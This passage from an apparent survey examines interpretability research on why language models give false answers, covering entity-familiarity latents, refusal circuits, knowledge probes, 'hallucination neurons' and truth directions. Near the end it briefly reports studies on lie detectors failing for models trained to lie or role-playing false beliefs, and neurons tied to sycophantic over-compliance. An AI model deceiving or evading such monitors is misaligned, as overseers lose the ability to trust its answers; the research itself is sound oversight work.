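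The best latents lie in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off, and the most general latents followed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. This is probably because a name usually spans several tokens. "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common on their own, and the model can recognise the player only after early attention heads have combined them at the last token. Latents in earlier layers also tended to be more specialised, which would fit a process that starts with cues specific to players or songs and later produces a general signal.

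### Turning the latents up

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of each model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They steered the model by adding a latent's direction to its hidden states at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that follow the question.

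Raising the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model confabulate. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-entity latent was raised.

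These were strong interventions. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself, which may push a model well outside its normal range. The researchers therefore compared the results with those for ten random latents at the same strength. They also ran a test that adds nothing. If $d$ is the latent's direction, written as a row of length 1, they changed each weight matrix that writes to the hidden state as follows:

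$$W' = W - W d^\top d$$

After this change, no part of the model can write along $d$. Refusals dropped sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on $d$ when it refuses. The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The latents also affect recall. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, help carry attributes from the entity to the last token. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention, even for known names, and raising the known-entity latent increased it.

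This suggests that if a user misspells a company's name and the unfamiliarity signal fires, the heads may not retrieve B even though the model has stored it. Nobody has shown that ordinary recall failures happen this way, but an overseer can easily test for this by correcting the spelling and asking again.

Asking the model whether it knows an entity is less informative. Gemma leaned towards "Yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a player or film, even for entities on which it had got every fact wrong. Steering with the latents shifted its answer in the expected direction, though only slightly for the known-entity latent.

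### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer such questions, as they had in their study of the cosine problem. *Circuit Tracing* explains that these graphs describe a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret replace the MLPs.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the default in Claude is to decline. The circuit works roughly as follows:

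1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both of these groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, other features determine the answer.

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, so nothing suppressed the model's default response, which was to decline to answer. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppressed this default, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess.

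The model also made up an answer, "pickleball", when the researchers removed the chat format and had it continue a sentence about Batkin's sport. One would expect a plausible guess from a model trained on text, where the name of a sport usually follows such words. Chat training seems to have taught the model to refuse instead, and a model that fails to refuse goes back to guessing.

This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, whereas a single unknown-entity latent was enough to make Gemma 2 2B decline almost everything. Anthropic says people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method is therefore better suited to studying how errors can arise than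 to diagnosing them one at a time.

### When a familiar name leads to a confabulation

The default refusal depends on whether the model recognises the subject, but the question is usually about one particular fact. A model can recognise a person's name without having learned that fact about them.

The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The guess was reasonable, since Karpathy works on the same subject. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

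The "known answer" features at least partly explain the difference. None of those found for Michael Jordan was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have made the model decline. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model declined instead of naming a paper. In Anthropic's account, these features had misfired. The model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, and it then had to give some answer.

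This explains how a model might name D in the company example. If the company is famous but the model has stored nothing about its chair, the company's name could suppress the refusal and lead the model to invent a chair. The same model might decline to answer about a company it had never come across, so partial knowledge could make a false answer more likely.

The Karpathy case is a single example. The graph shows why the model didn't decline to answer, but not whether a correct answer was available. The model may have stored the title of a paper that Karpathy did write and failed to recall it, in which case the false answer was also a recall failure. Rephrasing the question, or giving the model a passage that leads up to a real title, would help to settle this.

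A model can also invent an answer about a completely unfamiliar subject, and it does so more often for some relations than for others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about synthetic entities, using 15 relations such as which instrument a person played. Some relations are close to linear, meaning that a single linear function can turn a subject's hidden state into the answer. Such a function gives an output for any subject, including one the model has never seen. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A model that declines to answer about one attribute of an unfamiliar subject may therefore still invent an answer about another.

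### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

Latents that switch on or off give a crude reading, since most subjects are neither wholly familiar nor wholly unknown. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to give a graded one. They fed a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, took the hidden state at the end of the name from three layers about three-quarters of the way up, and averaged these into a vector $z$. The probe, called KEEN, then predicts the share of questions about that subject that the model will answer correctly:

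$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

The weights $\theta$ come from training on subjects with known results, and $\sigma$ keeps the output between 0 and 1. For George Washington, for example, the target share for Pythia 12B was 0.67, based on 12 questions.

On subjects the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. A similar probe predicted how factual a model's biography of a person would be, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe detects more than fame. Still, a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation in accuracy between subjects.

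KEEN's score can also stay high when a model stops answering correctly. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on paragraphs about one subject at a time, then tested it on other subjects. They examined 85 cases in which accuracy fell but the score didn't. Average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the subject's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still in the model, but its later layers were blocking them. A high KEEN score with a wrong answer can therefore point to a recall failure, although these cases were chosen because they showed that pattern.

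Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used a small neural network to read the hidden state at the end of the whole question rather than at the end of the name. One test used BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama 2 7B had probably seen in training, and headlines from 2024, published after the model's release. The network distinguished the two groups with about 80% accuracy.

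In a second test, the estimator predicted whether the model's response would be a hallucination, across 15 kinds of task from question answering to translation. It averaged 84% accuracy and took 0.05 seconds per question, while generating a response took more than 3 seconds. When the researchers asked the model whether it could answer accurately, its reply was nearly always yes.

The second result is less useful for diagnosis than the first, even though its accuracy is higher. Ji and colleagues labelled hallucinations without separating them by cause, so a high risk score doesn't necessarily mean the subject is unfamiliar to the model. The estimator also transferred poorly. One trained on question answering reached 73% on unseen question sets and 65% on translation, while one trained on translation reached only 38% on question answering.

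Ferrando and colleagues found something similar with a sparse autoencoder. They looked for latents whose activity just before the answer differed between questions that the chat model Gemma 2B had answered correctly and those it had answered wrongly. One latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It also fires on ordinary text about things that haven't been made public, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. They found it separately from the known-entity and unknown-entity latents, and it responds to the question as a whole, so it might catch some cases in which the model recognises the company but is unsure about the chair. It would still miss many errors.

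### Neurons that predict false answers

Other researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked each of six models trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. For each answer, they measured how large a part neuron $j$ played in the MLP's output $m_t$ at token $t$:

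$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert m_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert m_t \rVert}$$

Here $m_t^{(j)}$ is what the MLP would output if only neuron $j$ were active. The researchers then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The "H-neurons" are the fewer than 0.1% of neurons that kept a positive weight. The table shows how accurately these neurons identified false answers in four of the models, on sets in which half the responses were false.

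| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Made-up entities | Made-up entities, using random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The high scores on made-up entities may overstate how well the H-neurons detect confabulation. No correct answer exists for a made-up medicine, so the acceptable responses presumably declined or questioned the premise. These may be fairly easy to tell from confident answers, and even random neurons in Mistral 7B told the two apart 81% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons did worse than guessing.

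H-neurons may also represent something other than ignorance. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up a correct answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests, which the researchers call over-compliance. On this reading, H-neurons reflect a tendency to give the user an answer. That tendency could lead a model to confabulate when it lacks knowledge, but it could also make the model answer wrongly when it has the correct answer stored. The researchers' training set also mixed different causes of error, because a model can be wrong ten times out of ten when its answer is out of date or it has learned a falsehood.

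The classifiers also worked on the base versions of all six models, which had not yet had chat training. The known-entity and unknown-entity latents came from autoencoders trained on a base model. Both results suggest that the signals form while a model learns to predict text, and that chat training then uses them.

Replications support the detection result better than the idea of a few special neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two models with 4 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, four to nine of the 348,160 neurons predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from Google users. But 19 of the 22 neurons they checked were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier hadn't picked, and the classifier often picked a different set when retrained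 on resampled data. No neuron was picked for all three kinds of question.

Switching off the trivia neurons lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, though one might have hoped for a rise. The grading counted refusals as wrong, so part of the drop could come from the model refusing more often.

The signal may also vary by subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on other tasks. The tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong answer has little to do with an unfamiliar name. Poor transfer between such tasks is less surprising than between two sets of factual questions, and Gao and colleagues' neurons did carry over from trivia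 to biomedicine.

### What familiarity says about a false answer

Suppose an overseer can read a reliable familiarity signal at the company's name. The next table gives the reading to expect for each cause.

| What happened | False answer | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model has never come across the company and makes up a chair | D | Unfamiliar |
| The model recognises the company, has stored nothing about its chair and makes one up | D | Familiar |
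| The model names the chair from before the training cutoff | B | Familiar |
| Asked about 2022, the model has stored B but fails to recall it | A | Usually familiar |
| The model mistakes the company for a better-known one | E | Possibly familiar |

If the internal signals suggest that the model does not recognise what it is asked about, but it gives a specific name without any sign of doubt, it has probably made the name up. The overseer should then look the answer up instead of rewording the question. The main exception is when the question uses a misspelt or unusual form of a name that the model would otherwise recognise.

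A signal of familiarity rules out very little. It means the model has probably stored something about the company, but not necessarily the name of its chair. Gottesman and Geva point out that KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name the military academy he attended. Familiarity also doesn't show that a stored fact is current. When a model makes an error about a familiar subject, its hidden states can even look like those of ordinary recall.

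The last row of the table is the least certain. If a company is so obscure that the model should not recognise it, a signal of familiarity might indicate that the model has confused it with another company. But the extra letter in "Michael Joordan" was enough to trigger the unknown-entity latent, so a near-match isn't always mistaken for the real name. The signal at the company's name also can't show whether the model has misread the rest of the question, for example by answering who founded the company instead of what was asked.

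*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also separates familiarity from correctness, in several sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. It compares a familiarity signal, based on how widely activations are spread, with how often the models answer correctly about athletes they plausibly know.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested, in English and Chinese, whether a probe on a model's hidden states can identify why the model fails a question. The probe predicted whether a model would fail with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. In Chinese, a simple estimate of each question's difficulty did better (0.73 to 0.75). The probe was also used to separate failures where the answer was still available in the model from failures where it wasn't, but only one of eight results was clearly above chance. The spread of sampled answers predicted failure better than the probe did (0.73 to 0.81), but it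 was also weak at separating the two kinds of failure (0.46 to 0.66). Other models' results on the same question predicted failure best (0.86 to 0.93), and using them requires no access to hidden states.

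## Truthfulness directions and what they measure

Familiarity signals concern the subject of a question. A signal for whether the answer is true would be more useful, because an overseer could use it to catch a false answer without knowing the right one. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams reported finding such a signal in hidden states, often along a single direction. Later work has mostly questioned what the signal measures.

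### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It looks for a truth direction without using any information about which statements are true. Instead, it relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right answers to a clear question:

1. Write each question $q_i$ as two statements, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No".
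2. Run both through the model and record the hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe $p$ that turns each state into a probability that the statement is true, by minimizing the following loss.

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

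The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which side of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one.

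CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of the datasets tested whether a model understood a supplied text, such as a film review, so the results provide little evidence about recalling facts.

The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, much like the snowballing prompt in WACK. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA (82.1% before and 83.8% after), which suggests that the model's hidden states still contained information that its output no longer reflected.

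Both *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recount a 2023 objection by Farquhar et al. that CCS may find whichever feature stands out most, which may not be knowledge. If every prompt mentions a colleague's opinion, exactly one statement in each pair agrees with the colleague, so a probe that detects agreement can have just as low a loss as one that detects truth.

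### Statement classifiers and the problem of "not"

Other researchers used labels. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the hidden states of true and false statements. In the same year, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that a straight line through the space of hidden states is enough. One simple way to find such a line is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

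$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

A new statement's score is then $v \cdot h$. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, which makes it hard to argue that those classifiers detect truth.

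Bürger and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that truth varies along two directions instead of one. Their idea can be written as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average state, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ works for both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns $t_G + t_P$. In a negated sentence, truth shifts the hidden state along $t_G - t_P$, so the probe's score changes by

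$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe gets negated sentences backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found this in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they scored false sentences above true ones nearly every time. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The polarity direction $t_P$ dominated around layer 7, $t_P$ and $t_G$ were about equal at layer 12, and $t_G$ dominated after that. Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12, so their two-direction picture may describe one stage in the model's processing.

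Early layers would behave like this if they mainly encoded the association between Paris and France, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. In that case, a statement classifier could score very well without detecting truth, as long as its test sentences were all affirmative.

Probes also did worse on statements that took several steps to check, such as those that required counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could help a probe work on other factual tasks. The evidence is therefore much better for a direction that works on simple facts, in the right layers, than for a universal one.

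### From statements to the model's own answers

All these classifiers judge sentences supplied by a researcher, but an overseer needs to judge the model's own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes for this task on four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that the signal was strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes had usually read the end of the question or response. The table shows how well several signals distinguished right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, measured by AUROC.

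| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did about as well as the best output score. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, much of what a correctness probe detects is similar to what KEEN estimates from a subject's name, which is how much the model knows about that subject.

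The probes transferred poorly. Probes trained on one of ten datasets and tested on another often beat guessing but rarely beat the model's output scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Transfer was poor despite a lenient measure that counted a probe as successful even if it got the new task backwards.

Orgad and colleagues also sorted trivia questions by how the model behaved when it answered each one 30 times. They then trained a probe to recognise each pattern from a single answer.

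| Pattern | Definition | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | Gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | Gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

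The probes recognised scattered guesses well but repeated errors poorly, and stale answers and learned falsehoods are usually repeated errors. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can detect more than variation between answers, so its weakness here suggests that the hidden states contain little sign of these errors, at least in a form a linear probe can find.

The probes did better at comparing answers to the same question. When Orgad and colleagues had a correctness probe choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer. But a probe can't choose an answer the model never gives, so this doesn't help if the model has stored B as a company's chair and the right answer is C.

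### Why a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe marks an answer as false, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows better. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with those of linear probes, and named three kinds of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the model is confident in a wrong answer, but the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the probe is confident in the right one.
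- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions, and the model's own answers do better on others.

"Confabulation" here means a mismatch in confidence, whether or not the model invented anything. Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" to match earlier papers, but did not claim the models intended to mislead anyone.

Deception was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims on which the models did little better than guessing. GPT-J got 50.4% right and the probe 71.0%. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might have changed this result considerably. On science questions, the probe got 88.6% right and GPT-J 84.1%. Averaging their outputs gave 90.5%, so each had some information the other lacked. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

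The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When the researchers also trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states contain.

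This may also affect the finding in *Revealing economic facts* (2025) that, for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear models trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' text answers did. A linear model can learn from a few dozen labelled examples to combine what the hidden states contain about a region, such as its size and wealth, into an estimate that the language model never stored.

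### How much the hidden states add

An overseer needs a probe only when the output lacks the information the probe would provide. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

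The gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.89, so what looks like hidden knowledge was also present in the output scores. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Subtracting one fitted constant from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

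Comparing the output scores with the probe's scores can show where a failure occurs. If the output scores rank the options well but the answer never changes, the decision threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the output is missing information that the hidden states contain. If neither ranks them well, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. These experiments used logic problems, so they don't show how often each case arises when a model recalls facts.

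Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested knowledge more directly. For each of 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters, they estimated a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the direction was 3.4 to 26 percentage points less accurate than the model's best output score in all 36 comparisons.

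TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Even a direction based on the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of its accuracy. It also worked on separate true and false statements, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest it reflects the truth of the answer's text. The direction had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers think the output of larger models comes to reflect the same information.

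This is some evidence that a probe can detect a learned falsehood while the model repeats it. But a popular myth may be an unusually easy case, because the training data probably contains many corrections of it. A trade directory's misprint naming D as a company's chair might not be corrected anywhere.

A probe can also do well by picking up clues in the question. If a test combines easy old questions with questions about recent events, the year alone predicts many errors. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars ceremony. Kazei then compared each probe with simple predictors that used features such as the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty, but no hidden states.

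For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. They improved predictions of whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer by 7.4 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, and the signal largely carried over between datasets.

Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and that the technical reports on the other models describe no such step. If that explains the difference, a probe's success depends partly on how the model was trained, and an overseer can't assume that a probe that works on one model will work on another.

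Some work still assumes that hidden states reveal correctness, including *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on financial questions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier exists in a database, the gain was less than 0.005, partly because the detector was already close to perfect.

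### Associated and unassociated errors

The split that Cheang and colleagues make between associated and unassociated errors may explain why probes catch some errors and miss others. An associated error is one that depends on the subject of the question more than correct answers do on average. If $P$ and $P'$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the researchers block attention from the subject, this dependence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

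$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P')$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is 0 if blocking changes nothing and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ if $P$ and $P'$ have no tokens in common.

The link between Obama and Chicago that produces a wrong birthplace would produce a correct answer if the question were where Obama began his political career. "Portland", the invented birthplace of Brenda Johnston, comes mostly from the words "was born in the city of", so blocking her name should change little. These examples are only illustrations, and the experiments used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

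| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share for the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular ones. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will be more common in everyday use than in the dataset as a whole.

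Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama as AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
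| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The popularity score counts Wikipedia page views and contains no information about the answer, yet it identified unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. Much of a probe's success on these errors could therefore come from detecting that the subject is obscure.

The researchers also trained Llama to decline questions it had got wrong, while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% rate for questions it had originally answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to that kind of error.

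Hidden states may explain the difference. In a late layer, the last-token states behind unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 would mean that they all pointed the same way), compared with about 0.2 for associated errors and correct answers. The model could learn to decline in response to the pattern shared by unassociated errors, but associated errors had no such pattern. This fits Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

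### Does the split create the result?

The threshold affects which answers fall into each class, so it could also affect how easy each class is to detect. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the threshold, and that on each side of it, errors and correct answers depend on the subject to the same degree. A detector that measured only this dependence would have an AUROC of 0.75 on unassociated errors, because it would always rank them correctly against the half of the correct answers above the threshold and do no better than chance against the half below it.

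By the same reasoning, it would also have an AUROC of 0.75 on associated errors if it learned to treat strong dependence as a sign of error. The threshold alone would therefore make the two kinds of error equally easy to detect, whereas the best probe scored 0.93 and 0.69. The real distributions are surely less tidy, but the threshold probably doesn't fully explain the gap. It might have raised the 0.69, though, in which case that score overstates how much the probe detects about truth.

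The attention results are less independent than the others because the researchers also used attention to define the classes. As a separate check, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. But these hidden states are part of the same route that carries information about the subject to the output, so some agreement is expected.

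Probe placement also matters. The strongest probe read only the last token at the top layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer's own tokens, often in middle or later layers. A better-placed probe might catch more associated errors. The study also covered only four relations and two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so the results may not hold for large chat models.

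Evidence on larger models comes mainly from research on lies, where a model states something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. The detectors did better on prompted lies as models became more capable, but those that used internal activations did much worse on models trained to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier probes also failed when a model played a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Neither result shows whether honest mistakes are easier to detect in larger models.

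### Features for uncertainty and for error

If Cheang and colleagues are right, it should be hard to distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers in other ways too. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested this with sparse autoencoder latents and multiple-choice questions. They sorted the latents by two comparisons:

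- Uncertainty latents are more active when the model is right but unsure than when it is right and confident.
- Incorrectness latents are more active when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right.
- Mixed latents meet both conditions.

Llama 3.1 8B had 700 latents that met only the first condition, 255 that met only the second and 102 that met both. The pure incorrectness latents predicted whether an answer was right barely better than chance, and switching them off usually had little effect on accuracy. Just three mixed latents from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for the entropy of the model's output. The signals that predicted errors therefore largely tracked uncertainty too, as one would expect if the hidden states contain little information about truth beyond uncertainty.

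Some of the 255 may not be real incorrectness latents. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of latents without correcting for chance findings, and only 7.5% of the 255 kept the label under a looser definition of confidence. A signal could also be spread across too many latents for any single one to show it. In GPT-2 small, according to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), no single latent explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%.

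Switching off 55 of the mixed latents raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the entropy of its answers by 75%. The model became much more certain but only slightly more accurate, so an overseer would lose most of the warning its uncertainty had given.

### Evidence that the signal is more than recall

Comparisons between answers to the same question are the best evidence against a pure recall account. The subject is equally familiar whichever answer the model gives, so a probe that scores the right one higher must respond to something about the answer. Orgad and colleagues' probe and the one in *Inside-Out* often scored the right answer higher.

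*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of whether its answers to different questions were right, once the predictor took difficulty into account. These states could still be used to distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

A probe could do this by measuring how strongly the model associates an answer with the question. "Honolulu" might score higher than "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace because the model has stored that fact, even if it outputs "Chicago". This would explain how a probe can be more accurate than the model's own answer without detecting truth itself. It would also mean that the training data limits the probe's accuracy. If so, "recall" is too broad a term in Cheang and colleagues' conclusion, because a probe may detect both whether the model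 is drawing on stored facts and which answer those facts support.

### Which causes a probe can separate

A truthfulness probe is most likely to catch a confabulation about an obscure subject. If a model has stored nothing about a small company and names D as its chair, D should look like an error that the model doesn't associate with the company. If the model invents D as the chair of a famous company, the probe may or may not catch the error, because the model may choose a name that it associates with the company, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a paper it associated with Andrej Karpathy when asked for one he wrote.

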